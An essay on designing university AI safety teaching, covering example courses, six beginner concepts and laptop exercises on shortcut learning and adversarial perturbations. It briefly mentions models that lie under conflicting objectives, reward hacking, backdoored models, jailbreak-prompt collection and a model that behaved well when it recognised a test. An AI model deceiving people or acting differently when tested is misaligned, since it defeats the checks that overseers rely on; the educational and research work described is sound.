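Other courses start from mathematics. The University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026), a course on trustworthy machine learning, requires either a full machine learning course, or an applied one plus a course on the mathematics behind it. It covers robustness, uncertainty, interpretability and alignment. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a shared graduate course for 2026–27, goes further into theory. One week covers proofs that a neural network will behave correctly within stated limits. Another uses decision theory to study goal-directed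 systems, including why they might seek power or resist correction.

Mathematical results will probably go out of date more slowly than facts about particular models. But a proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and they may not hold for a large language model in use. Few undergraduates would be ready for the material. Still, MIT's *C42 AI Alignment* shows that a course can include mathematics and be accessible to beginners. It combines political theory with computer science and has problem sets, but it is open to all students and treats probability and basic algorithms as helpful background.

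Students can also teach. Berkeley's DeCal programme lets them teach courses for credit under a faculty sponsor, and students there have used it to teach AI safety. Student groups elsewhere run courses without credit. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from a group at MIT, is an eight-week reading group in small sections with no work between meetings. Another group, BASIS, adapted its policy fellowship's syllabus from one by Harvard students.

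A student-led course costs a department very little and can start quickly. However, it depends on organisers who will graduate, and students without homework can discuss experiments but hardly run them. Credit and a faculty sponsor help with both problems. The sponsor can keep the materials from year to year and set a minimum standard for the work.

A department without a free slot in the timetable might prefer a single intensive week. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* had three hours of lectures each morning and three hours of labs each afternoon from Monday to Thursday, then guest speakers on Friday. Any Oxford student could attend the lectures, but the labs were only for students in one doctoral programme. Restricting the labs limits their cost, but a week leaves students little time to recover from a failed experiment.

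### Harvard's research seminar in full

Boaz Barak first taught Harvard's CS 2881R in autumn 2025 with four teaching fellows. He designed it to give graduate students and advanced undergraduates research experience. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) required probability, information theory, machine learning and the ability to train a basic neural network. In total, 274 people filled in an interest form. Applicants had to complete a preliminary homework about a month before the first class, and Barak offered up to $40 towards the computing costs in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. The staff chose students by their homework score, interest and background. Harvard's *2025 Fall Individual Report FAS-COMPSCI 2881R-Topics in Foundations of ML* (2025) records a final enrolment of 65 and student ratings above the department's average.

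Admission by homework tests whether applicants can do the work, and it gives the staff a class of students with similar skills. It also selects for prior commitment. For example, Jay, who wrote a blog post with fellow students Natalia and Atticus about the first class, was already helping to run Harvard's student AI safety group. The format therefore suits a department that wants to train researchers more than one that wants to teach ordinary programmers about failures.

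Each week students read papers before class and commented on them online, which showed Barak what they found confusing. Most weeks, students who had run a small experiment on the topic also presented it for about 15 minutes. For the class on security, the syllabus proposed that one team collect prompts that get past a model's safeguards while another measured whether more reasoning helped the model resist such prompts. For the class on deception, students were to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead models to lie.

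Barak had worried that groups would not manage anything in so little time. Four weeks into the term, he wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that the experiments were going well. He particularly valued hearing about the failures, which published papers usually leave out.

Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) had two larger assignments. At mid-term, students reproduced a result from one of five papers and added a small variation, such as trying another model or dataset. For the final project, most students worked in groups of two to four, and they could extend this kind of replication or try something new. They submitted a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. One group studied how a model can pass on a hidden trait, such as liking owls, to a second model through lists of numbers. Two groups looked for ways to identify an unknown model by asking it a few questions.

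Replication is practical for teachers because reproducing a published graph is hard, but checking the result is easy. The variation also matters, because without it a student could tell a coding agent to run the paper's original code. The course encouraged students to use generative AI and expected more ambitious work in return.

The course reimbursed each group up to about $50 for the mid-term project and $500 for the final one. If all 65 students had worked in groups of three, the roughly 22 groups could have claimed at most about $12,100, but most groups spent much less. Staff time was harder to reduce. Every group had to write a one-page proposal and meet a member of staff, and most chose the head teaching fellow, who kept the meetings to 30 minutes. He also collected a long list of project ideas. Only about five projects came from it, but he would put in a similar effort again.

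Guest lecturers were a highlight for many students, but they also raised a question of independence. Barak works part-time on alignment at OpenAI, which the syllabus disclosed, and he admitted that he found OpenAI speakers easier to get. Eight of the ten guests named in the syllabus worked for companies that build leading models (four at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind). The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which study AI safety outside the big laboratories. Some students wanted more time to question the speakers and challenge contested claims.

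Barak called the course a "tasting menu" and was unsure whether it struck the right balance between technical and philosophical material. Some students asked for more technical lectures or optional problem sets. The head teaching fellow's list of changes was mostly practical:

- Start the final projects earlier than November, since they were due in early December.
- Publish the grading criteria along with each assignment.
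- Give the weekly experiments clearer instructions and some credit.
- Check a little more strictly that students have done the reading.

Students also wanted all the information on one website instead of several. The head teaching fellow thought the format could work without famous guests, but he doubted it would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and could cope with vague instructions. A department adapting it for undergraduates would need fixed deadlines, clearer marking and probably fewer open-ended projects.

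When the course returned in autumn 2026, the topics came in a different order. Lecture notes by Barak (2026) show that the second class was about AI's hacking abilities, taught by Nicholas Carlini, who had lectured on attacks against models the year before. AI self-improvement moved from week six to week four, economics from week nine to week five, and reward hacking from week eight to week six, where it was part of a class with John Schulman on grading and alignment. Two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, replaced OpenAI's chief economist as teachers of the economics class. In 2025, weeks four and five had covered the rules that companies write for their models' behaviour and for acceptable content. Neither topic had its own class in the first six weeks of 2026.

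### Textbooks, open courses and material that changes

Few lecturers could rebuild a course that much every year, but they can start from existing materials. The suggested materials for the Fields Academy course include Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* and lecture notes from Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. A textbook gives a new lecturer consistent terms and a sensible order. Lecture notes are often more recent, but they tend to assume the prerequisites of the course they were written for.

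In 2022, Hendrycks also created *Introduction to ML Safety*, an open course for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. It has recorded lectures, slides, and written and programming assignments. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, it is for people who know machine learning but may not already accept that AI could threaten human survival. Students implement defences against adversarial examples, detect unusual inputs and look for backdoors. These assignments are still useful for a separate course, but the lecture list predates ChatGPT and omits prompt injection and coding agents, so a lecturer would have to add both.

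For a short module, one tested assignment is more useful than a complete syllabus. The lecturer should complete the assignment first on an ordinary student laptop and time it. Fixing code that depends on an old software library or a discontinued online model can easily take up the whole class.

It also helps to teach lasting ideas separately from examples. Suppose a lecturer's three-hour module spends two hours on proxy objectives and testing and one on a recent incident. Each summer she replaces the incident and reruns the code, but keeps the first two hours unchanged. A longer course also needs some flexibility during the term. Stanford's 2024 syllabus allowed changes to the readings up to 14 days before a class, which let instructors add new work without surprising students.

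Companies can make practical work affordable. At UC San Diego, Thinking Machines partly supported students' homework and projects by giving them access to its service for training models. The course page stated that sponsors had no influence on grading or content. An instructor should have a version of each assignment that works without the donated service, in case the company withdraws it.

### What goes wrong in class

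If a course presents one danger after another, students may conclude that alignment is too hard, that time has run out and that disaster is inevitable. One teacher, about to give an AI safety course for the fourth time, listed this among the main risks. Her remedy is to spend time on current research and policy work, including work that students could join, and to discuss proposals for pausing AI development. A simple way to do this is to follow each failure with an attempted repair that students can test, even if the repair only partly works.

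The same teacher warns that students get confused when they hear about AI systems suddenly threatening humanity without learning where those systems came from, so she starts with the history of AI and leads up to language models. For enthusiastic programmers who see no problem, she recommends familiar industry terms and plenty of examples. When students object that ethics matters more than alignment, she describes current ethical failures as cases of misalignment. This works for a model that discriminates because of a badly chosen objective, but less well for a system that does exactly what its owners intend, such as mass surveillance, where the students' objection deserves a direct answer.

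She had mostly avoided these problems in her own classes, so her list is better evidence of what an experienced teacher prepares for than of how often the problems occur. The list includes indifference as well as despair, since students may treat the course as just another line on their transcript. She connects the material to what her students already study, often psychology or economics, and suggests further courses and careers.

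Some students react strongly to the idea that advanced AI could change their lives. When Barak asked for advice before his first course, a commenter on *Call for suggestions* predicted that many students would decide that advanced AI was about to change their life plans and would want guidance. A lecturer can prepare by keeping office hours free after the classes on forecasts and by presenting conflicting forecasts.

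Barak's exercise in writing rules for a model took much longer than he had planned, so he postponed the experiment and skipped some material. A three-hour module has no later class to move things to, as his 13-week course did, so the lecturer should decide beforehand what to leave out.

### One lecturer, no GPUs and three free hours

A hypothetical department has 120 computer science students in each year, one lecturer who can teach AI safety, three free class hours and no GPUs, the chips used to train large models. The lecturer teaches a required software engineering course to all 120 students and a machine learning elective to 40.

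An embedded module is the most practical format. A separate course would take too long, since even the shorter example above took 24 hours. A thread of one hour in each of three courses would fit the evidence on spacing, but the lecturer would have to either persuade two colleagues to teach unfamiliar material or teach it for them.

The lecturer should use the required course rather than the elective. The same three hours there reach three times as many people, including those who would never choose the subject, and software engineering students learn testing anyway. Students in the elective already know how to train a model, but those in the required course may not, so the lecturer should provide a small loan model that is already trained and runs on a laptop.

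In the first hour, the lecturer explains how the model learned from past loans, and students write down where they expect it to fail. In the second, they work in pairs to test it on different groups of applicants and on loans from a recession. In the third, each pair proposes a fix and argues that its drawbacks are acceptable. The lecturer also spends 10 minutes reading the model's weights with the class to explain one wrong decision, and 15 minutes on a recent incident with an AI agent. She chooses a new incident every year and skips it if she runs late.

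The module needs no computing budget, whereas giving 40 groups of three the $50 that Harvard allowed for a mid-term project would cost up to $2,000. The main requirement is her time. She will need about 50 hours to prepare in the first year, if the Harvard philosophers' hours are a guide, and another ten to mark 60 short reports at ten minutes each. Using an existing open assignment could considerably reduce the preparation.

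Students who want more can use MAIA's curriculum to run a reading group without staff. In the second year, the lecturer can ask the colleague who teaches theory for 15 minutes of class time after Rice's theorem, to begin a thread of AI safety material across courses. She should also have the module added to the software engineering course's official description so that the next lecturer doesn't drop it.

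## Concepts that beginners can learn, and the order to teach them in

A beginner who remembers only a few things from a class on AI safety should remember ideas that will still apply when today's models are gone. Six such ideas suit students with little or no machine learning, and they make most sense in this order:

1. A proxy objective differs from the goal.
2. Performance can fall under distribution shift.
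3. Good average performance can hide bad worst cases.
4. Passing tests does not prove safety.
5. A right answer can come from wrong reasoning.
6. Human oversight fails when people cannot check the output.

The order roughly follows the stages of developing and using a model. Developers choose what to train it on, the model receives new data, someone measures its performance and decides whether to release it, and then people try to supervise it. Students can't judge whether a model will keep working next year until they know what it learned to predict.

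This order is based on judgement rather than experiment. Little is known about how best to teach AI to school pupils, according to *AI Learning Priorities for All K-12 Students* (2025), a joint report by the American Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA) and AI4K12, an initiative that drafts guidelines for teaching AI in schools. University courses also order the topics differently. Stanford's 2024 course went from reward functions to data, robustness and interpretability, and ended with a class on supervising advanced AI. *Introduction to ML Safety* covers proxies only after robustness, according to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, but its students already know machine learning. Beginners can start with proxies because the idea can be taught using only arithmetic, without a trained model.

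Each idea also has a misconception that a teacher can look for. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* names misconceptions about AI as one of the main challenges for schools, but doesn't say how common any of them is. A teacher can find out how common one is in their class by asking a question before the lesson and a similar one afterwards.

### A proxy objective differs from the goal

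A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers train a system to optimize in place of what people want. Unit tests, which are small automatic checks on one part of a program, can also fail to measure what people want. Suppose the only test for a sorting function checks that no item in the output is smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list passes, even though the specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input.

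AI4K12's *Draft Big Idea 5* (2022) has a good example for pupils aged about 14 to 18, in which a system uses past medical spending to estimate how sick patients are. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has good insurance and spent $8,000 last year, while the other has none and spent $2,000. A program that offers extra care to the highest spenders will choose the insured patient. The only mathematics pupils need is ranking the same people by two numbers.

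A better model doesn't solve this problem, though many people expect it to. Teachers can check whether students expect this by asking, "The hospital collects ten times as much data, and the model now predicts spending perfectly. Does it find the sickest patients?" It doesn't, because it still ranks patients by spending. Reward hacking can even get worse as the system gets better at raising its score.

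Students may then start to see a proxy problem in every system they dislike. The AILit Framework, which the OECD and the European Commission published for schools in June 2026, has advanced learners look at chatbot features that might be there to increase engagement, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies. If the company wanted people to spend more time with the chatbot, the system is doing what its developers intended. The conflict is then between the company and its users, and measuring engagement more accurately would not help the users.

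### Performance can fall under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An ordinary program can fail in the same way. On an American invoice, "1.234" means a little more than one, but on a German invoice it means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four. A program written for American invoices will record the German price as a thousand times too small without showing an error message, and models often fail without an error message too.

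A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each group, weighted by the group's share of cases. Suppose a bank's loan model is right about 95% of applicants with steady jobs and 60% of those who have recently lost one. In a good year the second group makes up 2% of applicants, so overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%. In a recession the second group makes up 20%, and overall accuracy falls to 88% although the model has not changed.

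Everyday AI, a set of school lessons, has pupils train their own models and learn that a larger dataset doesn't necessarily reduce bias if it lacks diversity. University teachers could ask their students, "A model trained on 10,000 loans from good years fails in a recession. Would 90,000 more loans from the same years fix it?" The extra loans would give the bank a more exact picture of good years, but very little information about a recession.

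Some students also assume that a model keeps learning from its mistakes while people use it. AI4K12's *Draft Big Idea 3* (2020) corrects this for pupils aged about 11 to 14 by explaining that using a trained model does not change it. A teacher can ask what happens if the loan model wrongly rejects Ana on Monday and she submits the same form on Tuesday. Unless someone has retrained the model or changed the system around it, she gets the same answer.

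### Good average performance can hide bad worst cases

A system can do well on average but badly for one group of people or one kind of input. Computer science students already know this from algorithms. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, needs about 156,000 comparisons on average to sort 10,000 items in random order. A simple version that always splits the list at its first item needs about 50 million if the list is already in order. People often sort lists that are already in order, so this worst case is not unusual.

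AI4K12 introduces a version of this idea to children aged about five to eight, who learn that a computer's decision can work for most people but harm others. For older primary pupils, it gives the example of speech recognition that works well for native English speakers and poorly for people with accents.

Teachers can use the same example to find out whether students believe that "98% accurate" means 98% accurate for everybody. They can ask, "A phone system understands 98% of callers, and 2% of callers have a particular accent. Could it misunderstand every caller with that accent?" It could, if it understood everyone else. To work this out, students need only the weighted average from the recession example.

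Worst cases matter even more when an attacker is looking for them, because the attacker can produce an adversarial example whenever it is useful, even one that might almost never occur by chance.

Splitting the results by group finds some of these failures but leaves less evidence about each group. If the phone company tests 1,000 callers, only about 20 will have the accent. Even if the system correctly recognizes what all 20 say, the company has learned little about how often it fails for callers with that accent.

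### Passing tests does not prove safety

Tests can reveal a failure, but passing every test only puts a likely upper limit on how often failures happen. A student might write a leap-year function that returns true whenever the year is divisible by four. It would pass 199 tests in a row, one for each year from 1901 to 2099. It is wrong about 2100, which is divisible by four but is not a leap year.

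For a system that fails at random, students can calculate how much a clean result tells them. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of uses, and each test is an independent random draw from those uses. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

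(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Students who haven't learned logarithms can check this by computing 0.99^300 on a calculator, which gives about 0.049. If a system fails 1% of the time, about one in twenty teams would see no failures in 300 tests. A million uses of that system would bring about 10,000 failures. For the phone company's 20 callers, the rule gives 15% (the exact figure is 13.9%). To bring the bound down to one in a million, a team would need about three million tests without a failure.

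A lecturer can introduce this by asking, "A model passes 300 tests out of 300, and a million people are about to use it. How many failures should we be prepared for?" Many students will probably say none, or a handful. After the lesson, some may make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model fails 1% of the time. The 1% is an upper bound, and the true rate could be zero. This bound applies only if the model passes every test. With one failure in 300 tests, it rises to about 1.6%.

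The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent. If a team writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 tests but perhaps little more information than 30 would give. The bound for 30 tests is about 10%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose all 300 test loans come from good years, but a tenth of next year's applicants live in a region in recession, where the model misjudges 30% of applicants. Those errors alone produce an overall failure rate of 3%, three times the upper bound calculated from the tests. Adding more loans from good years would lower the calculated bound but would not make it more accurate. The AI4K12 chart's entry for ages 14 to 18 describes a test set as giving an "unbiased prediction" of performance on new inputs, but omits the condition that the new inputs must come from the same source as the test set.

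Finally, the bound assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, so no number of those tests would have revealed what the cars emitted on the road. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised a similar concern about a language model, which behaved well when it recognised a test. If a model can tell tests from use, the 3/n bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

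### A right answer can come from wrong reasoning

A model's reasoning here means the procedure that takes it from input to output. That procedure can give the right answer in every test and still be wrong. For example, a function meant to square a number might add the number to itself instead. It passes tests with 0 and 2, because 0 + 0 = 0 × 0 and 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. A test with 3 exposes the error, because the function returns 6 instead of 9.

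AI4K12 describes a loan classifier with the same kind of fault. Most of the rejected applicants in its training data lived in one town, so it might reject everyone who lives there. It would be right about the residents who couldn't repay, but only by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. To find the fault, a tester needs an application for which judging by town and judging by ability to repay give different answers, such as one from a resident with a high income and a perfect repayment record.

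This takes logic more than calculation, although a table that counts repayments by town and income helps. Students who think a correct answer proves a correct method can consider whether two loan models that agree on all 500 test applications must use the same rule. The rules may differ, and a useful follow-up is to ask which application the models would decide differently.

Language models make the problem harder because they can also write explanations. In one activity in the AILit Framework, learners compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem, and its explanation, with the method their teacher taught. This is a good way to check the mathematics, but a correct explanation doesn't establish how the model reached its answer, because the model could have memorised the answer and then written out the textbook method.

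### Human oversight fails when people cannot check the output

Human oversight means that people monitor a system and can correct or stop it. Oversight fails if they can't tell good output from bad in the time they have. Programmers know this from code review, where a colleague approves a change before it goes into the product. A reviewer can read a 20-line change carefully, but with a 2,000-line change due in an hour, she may check only the formatting before approving it.

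Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 decisions a day, 50 of them wrong, and a loan officer needs ten minutes to check one properly. Checking all 1,000 would take 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight hours each. If the bank employs only one officer, she has just under half a minute per decision. If she catches ten of the mistakes, she approves the other 40.

Whether oversight works depends partly on the task, not only on how much time is available. A teacher can demonstrate this by showing a class two translations of a sentence into a language that nobody in the room knows, then asking which is better. The students can't tell, however long they look. But anyone can check that two numbers are the factors of a third by multiplying them, even if finding the factors was very hard.

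Having a person approve every decision does not by itself make a system safe. Teachers can check whether students understand this by asking, "A doctor must approve each diagnosis an AI system makes, but she sees only the diagnosis and not the scan. Which mistakes could she catch?" She could catch a diagnosis that contradicts what she knows about the patient, but not a plausible one based on a misread scan. Students can then say what she would need to see and how long she would need to review it.

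### Matching the ideas to the course

Students can start learning all six ideas in secondary school, but what they can do with them depends on whether they can write a program or train a model.

| Idea | Secondary school | First programming course | First machine learning course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy objective | Find a way to win points without doing the task | Write a wrong function that passes the tests | Compare the training score with the outcome people want |
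| Distribution shift | Apply a sorting rule to unfamiliar objects | Run a program on another country's number formats | Measure accuracy on data from a later year |
| Averages and worst cases | Split a class survey by group | Time an algorithm on its worst input | Report accuracy and sample size for each group |
| Limits of tests | Draw beads from a bag | Find an input that the tests miss | Derive the 3/n bound and check its assumptions |
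| Right answer, wrong reasoning | Guess the rule behind some examples | Tell apart two functions that agree on the tests | Build a test on which two features disagree |
| Human oversight | Judge a translation nobody can read | Review a long change in a short time | Estimate how many errors reviewers miss |

In the bead exercise, the teacher puts 99 white beads and one red bead in a bag. Each pupil draws a bead and puts it back, 20 times in total. About 82% of pupils will never see the red bead, and they can discuss whether they would have called the bag safe.

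The first, fourth and fifth ideas fit naturally in a first programming course, because students there are already writing tests. According to *AI and Machine Learning Module*, American school standards from 2017 ask pupils to test programs "using a range of test cases", so some students will arrive with practice. Distribution shift and differences between groups are much more convincing in a machine learning course, where students can measure them on a model they trained themselves. If a programming lecturer has only one hour, I suggest teaching proxies and the limits of tests, since students can discover both by trying to cheat a set of unit tests.

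A course without technical prerequisites can still be difficult. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) describes a course at the University of Texas at Austin that assumed no technical knowledge. In the final survey, 51% of respondents found the readings difficult, compared with 30% for the lectures. Guest speakers had chosen the readings, and participants asked for more examples and news articles. A worked case is therefore probably a better first reading than a research paper.

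Emory University's *Emory expands AI literacy with new undergraduate course for all majors* describes a two-credit course on how AI systems work and their limits, without coding, calculus or linear algebra. One student says she would not have enrolled if it had involved coding, which suggests that a course without programming can reach people whom a computer science course would put off. The article doesn't report what students learned.

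### What the school frameworks ask for

AI4K12 and the AILit Framework cover much of this material for schools, but neither covers all six ideas fully, so university lecturers may still need to teach some of them.

AI4K12 organises its guidelines around five "big ideas", including how computers learn and how AI affects society, and divides each into four age bands. The guidelines are strongest on distribution shift and shortcuts. Pupils aged 11 to 14 learn that bias can result from inputs that don't resemble the training data or from irrelevant correlations in it. Even the youngest group is asked how a computer would classify green gummy bears if all the healthy foods in its dataset were green vegetables and the unhealthy ones were doughnuts, cake and candy bars.

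AI4K12's *Grade Band Progression Charts* still presents all five of the guidelines' charts as drafts open to comment, and the chart on learning dates from 2020, before ChatGPT was released. CSTA and AI4K12 say that not every pupil will study AI as deeply as the guidelines describe.

CSTA's *Prioritized Foundational K-12 AI Learning Outcomes* (2025) sets out a shorter list for all pupils. By the end of school, they should be able to take a model from a question through data collection, training and evaluation to improvement, and explain their assumptions at each step. A teacher could fit the first four ideas into that project. But the list doesn't require pupils to work out what remains unknown after a clean test, and it doesn't mention reward hacking or the limits of human review.

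The AILit Framework has 19 competences, each at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. In *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, Rowe (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. The final version puts more emphasis on judgement, including the decision not to use AI at all. The framework suits the sixth idea best, since in one competence learners decide whether to accept, revise or reject an output. In one activity, pupils check AI recommendations for restaurants in their hometown against other sources and their own experience. A teacher could repeat the activity with a city that nobody in the class has visited, to show how much harder checking is there.

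The framework also covers unequal performance, using facial recognition as the example, and the evaluation of AI systems with set criteria and test cases. Pupils define what would make a music recommender successful, which comes close to the proxy problem, but they don't have to look for ways a system could meet the criteria and still fail. The framework doesn't cover the statistics of a test that finds no failures, which is reasonable because it also serves primary schools.

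The AILit Framework discourages pupils from using phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands". Precise language helps beginners, because saying "the model wanted to cheat" can stop them from asking what its training rewarded. But the framework also states as fact that AI lacks authentic understanding. Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about what understanding requires, and none of the six ideas depends on the answer.

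These frameworks will take years to change what first-year students know. SDCOE's *CSTA Computer Science Standards 2026 Released at July National Conference* (2026) reports that the teachers' association released its new American standards only in July 2026. A lecturer should therefore still teach the six ideas from the beginning and use a short quiz to find out what students can skip.

### Topics to leave for later courses

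Deceptive behaviour is harder to teach than any of the six ideas. A model behaves deceptively if it leads people to believe something false because this serves an objective it has learned. For instance, it might follow its instructions only when it detects a test. Suppose a chatbot says it has run a program when it hasn't. It may have made an error, copied a phrase common in its training data, or learned that claiming success earns a higher score. The output is the same in each case, so students need other evidence to tell which happened.

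*Introduction to ML Safety* distinguishes between truthful models, whose outputs are true, and honest models, whose outputs match their internal representations. Students can test truthfulness with a reference book, but testing honesty requires methods for examining a model's activations. They also need to understand how training with rewards can change a model's behaviour. Without this background, they are likely to attribute every false statement to human motives or dismiss deception as science fiction.

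The course described in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* covers trojans, which are models with a backdoor, before deceptive models. This is a good order because a teacher can plant the hidden trigger and therefore knows whether a student's detection method has worked. When a real model is suspected of deception, nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided, also belongs in a later course. One method is to have a model point out flaws in another model's answer. The sixth idea explains why such methods are necessary, but testing them is difficult. An experimenter needs a task to which she knows the answer but which the reviewers can't check unaided, and she has to show that the helper model improves their judgement and doesn't just make them more confident. Students therefore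 need some experience of experimental design and an understanding of how developers train models on human judgements.

A beginner's course can still mention both subjects. Biswas and colleagues covered alignment and existential threats in the 13th of their 14 lectures, which required no technical background. Tan and colleagues taught the main problems of alignment in weeks five and six of seven, after machine learning and generative models. Students in such courses can learn what the problems are and discuss them sensibly. They will usually need a machine learning course and some practice with interpretability before they can judge whether an experiment has found deception or whether an oversight method works.

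## Classroom exercises with small models that fail

Each of the three exercises below runs on an ordinary laptop and takes about an hour. One needs only a spreadsheet until its last step, and the others need a few lines of Python. Before every run, students write down the result they expect, so the class can discuss any results that differ.

### A wildlife camera that looks at the ground

This exercise is meant to show that a model can learn a shortcut because the shortcut is the best predictor in the training data. Such a model will pass ordinary tests.

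Suppose a model has to tell camels from cows in wildlife camera photos. Working with real photos would take the whole hour, so the class uses a table with one row per photo. The columns give the animal, whether a detector found a hump, and whether the ground is sand or grass. The hump clue is right in 90% of rows, because a camel facing the camera may not show its hump. The ground clue is right in 95%, because most camels were standing on sand and most cows on grass. The two clues' errors are independent.

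1. Each pair of students generates 1,000 training rows with random numbers, half camels and half cows, and then 1,000 test rows in the same way.
2. They measure how often each clue is right in the training rows and keep the better one as their model.
3. They check the model on the test rows.
4. They generate 1,000 rows for a zoo, where a coin toss decides what each animal stands on, and check the model again.
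5. They train a logistic regression, the kind of model used for the loans earlier, on both clues together and repeat the two checks.

| Rule | Training photos | Test photos from the same place | Zoo photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a hump | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Look at the ground | 95% | 95% | 50% |

Students may be surprised that the ordinary test reveals no problems, but this is because the test photos show camels on sand, just as the training photos do.

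The model with both clues makes exactly the same predictions as the ground rule, though many students also expect it to do better because it can take the hump into account. In 1,000 training photos, both clues are right in about 855, only the ground clue is right in 95, only the hump clue in 45, and neither in 5. The ground clue is right in 95 of the 140 photos where the clues disagree, so the model learns to follow it. At the zoo, the clues disagree in about 500 photos, and the model gets only about 50 of those right.

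To repair the model, students add photos with unrelated backgrounds to the training data and work out how many they need. After they add m of them, the ground clue is right in 950 + 0.5m photos and the hump clue in 900 + 0.9m, so the hump clue is right more often once m is greater than 125. Students should also try adding the same number of ordinary photos, which leaves the ground clue more accurate, to confirm that the new backgrounds made the difference. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a similar check. It repairs image models with altered pictures that a "teacher" accepts or rejects, and it tests a teacher who decides at random to show that the improvement doesn't come from extra pictures alone.

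The most common technical problem is using too few rows. With 100 rows instead of 1,000, about one pair of students in ten will find that the hump clue does at least as well as any other clue in training, so the rest of the exercise won't make sense to them.

A student will probably object that the ground is a good clue. That is true if the camera never moves, and the class should discuss which rule the wildlife park ought to buy. Students can also discuss whether the ground would still be a shortcut if every camel had been standing on sand. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to define these loosely used terms, argues that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. Finally, the class can consider how a tester with no zoo photos could have found the problem by looking at the 140 photos on which the clues disagree.

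### What the husky and wolf study tested

The best-known demonstration of a shortcut is a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers made it bad on purpose, though lecturers often present the flaw as an accident. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), they trained a logistic regression on features from an existing image network, using 20 photos chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

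The study tested 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the model mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with explanations from LIME, a method that marks the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, and answered the same questions again.

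| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are large, but the sample was small and no comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after being asked how the model worked. The result also doesn't show how often real models learn shortcuts, because the researchers planted this one.

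The same paper has a less famous example that suits the camera exercise better, because nobody planted the shortcut. The researchers trained a text classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using old newsgroup messages that contained clues such as headers and authors' names. The original classifier scored 94.0% on test messages from the same collection, and a version trained without many of these clues scored 88.6%. But on web pages about the same two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on those pages.

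A lecturer can use the "before" half of the husky study as a five-minute opening. Students look at ten predictions, including the two mistakes, and say what they think the model is using. More than half of the graduate students in the study missed the snow at this stage, so undergraduates who miss it have no reason to be embarrassed.

### Many small changes to a picture

The second exercise shows why changes too small to matter individually can overturn a decision when made to hundreds of inputs at once. Like the small loan model, a linear classifier adds up its weighted inputs to get a score. To lower the score, an attacker decreases every input with a positive weight by a small amount e and increases every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by e times the absolute value of that input's weight, so the total drop is e times the sum of the absolute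 values of the weights.

Students should first do this by hand. With weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 and inputs of 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.34. If e is 0.1, each input moves by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score. The inputs become 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and the score falls to 0.20. The drop of 0.14 equals 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1.4.

An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the model has 784 inputs instead of four. If the average absolute weight is 0.05, the absolute weights add up to 39.2, and changing every pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 3.92. For an image with a score of 2, the score falls to −1.92 and the model's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.13.

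The calculation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, and 99% after the attack changed every pixel by 0.25.

The class can use the same task. Training takes little time on a laptop, but the lecturer should hand out the images as a file so that 40 people don't try to download them at once.

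1. Students train the model with 3s as the positive class, pick a 3 that it recognises, and spend five minutes trying to fool it by editing pixels by hand.
2. They add up the absolute weights, calculate the smallest e that should change the answer, and then apply the attack to check.
3. They add or subtract the same amount at random from each pixel and compare the new score.
4. They mix original and altered images and ask another pair to read the digits.

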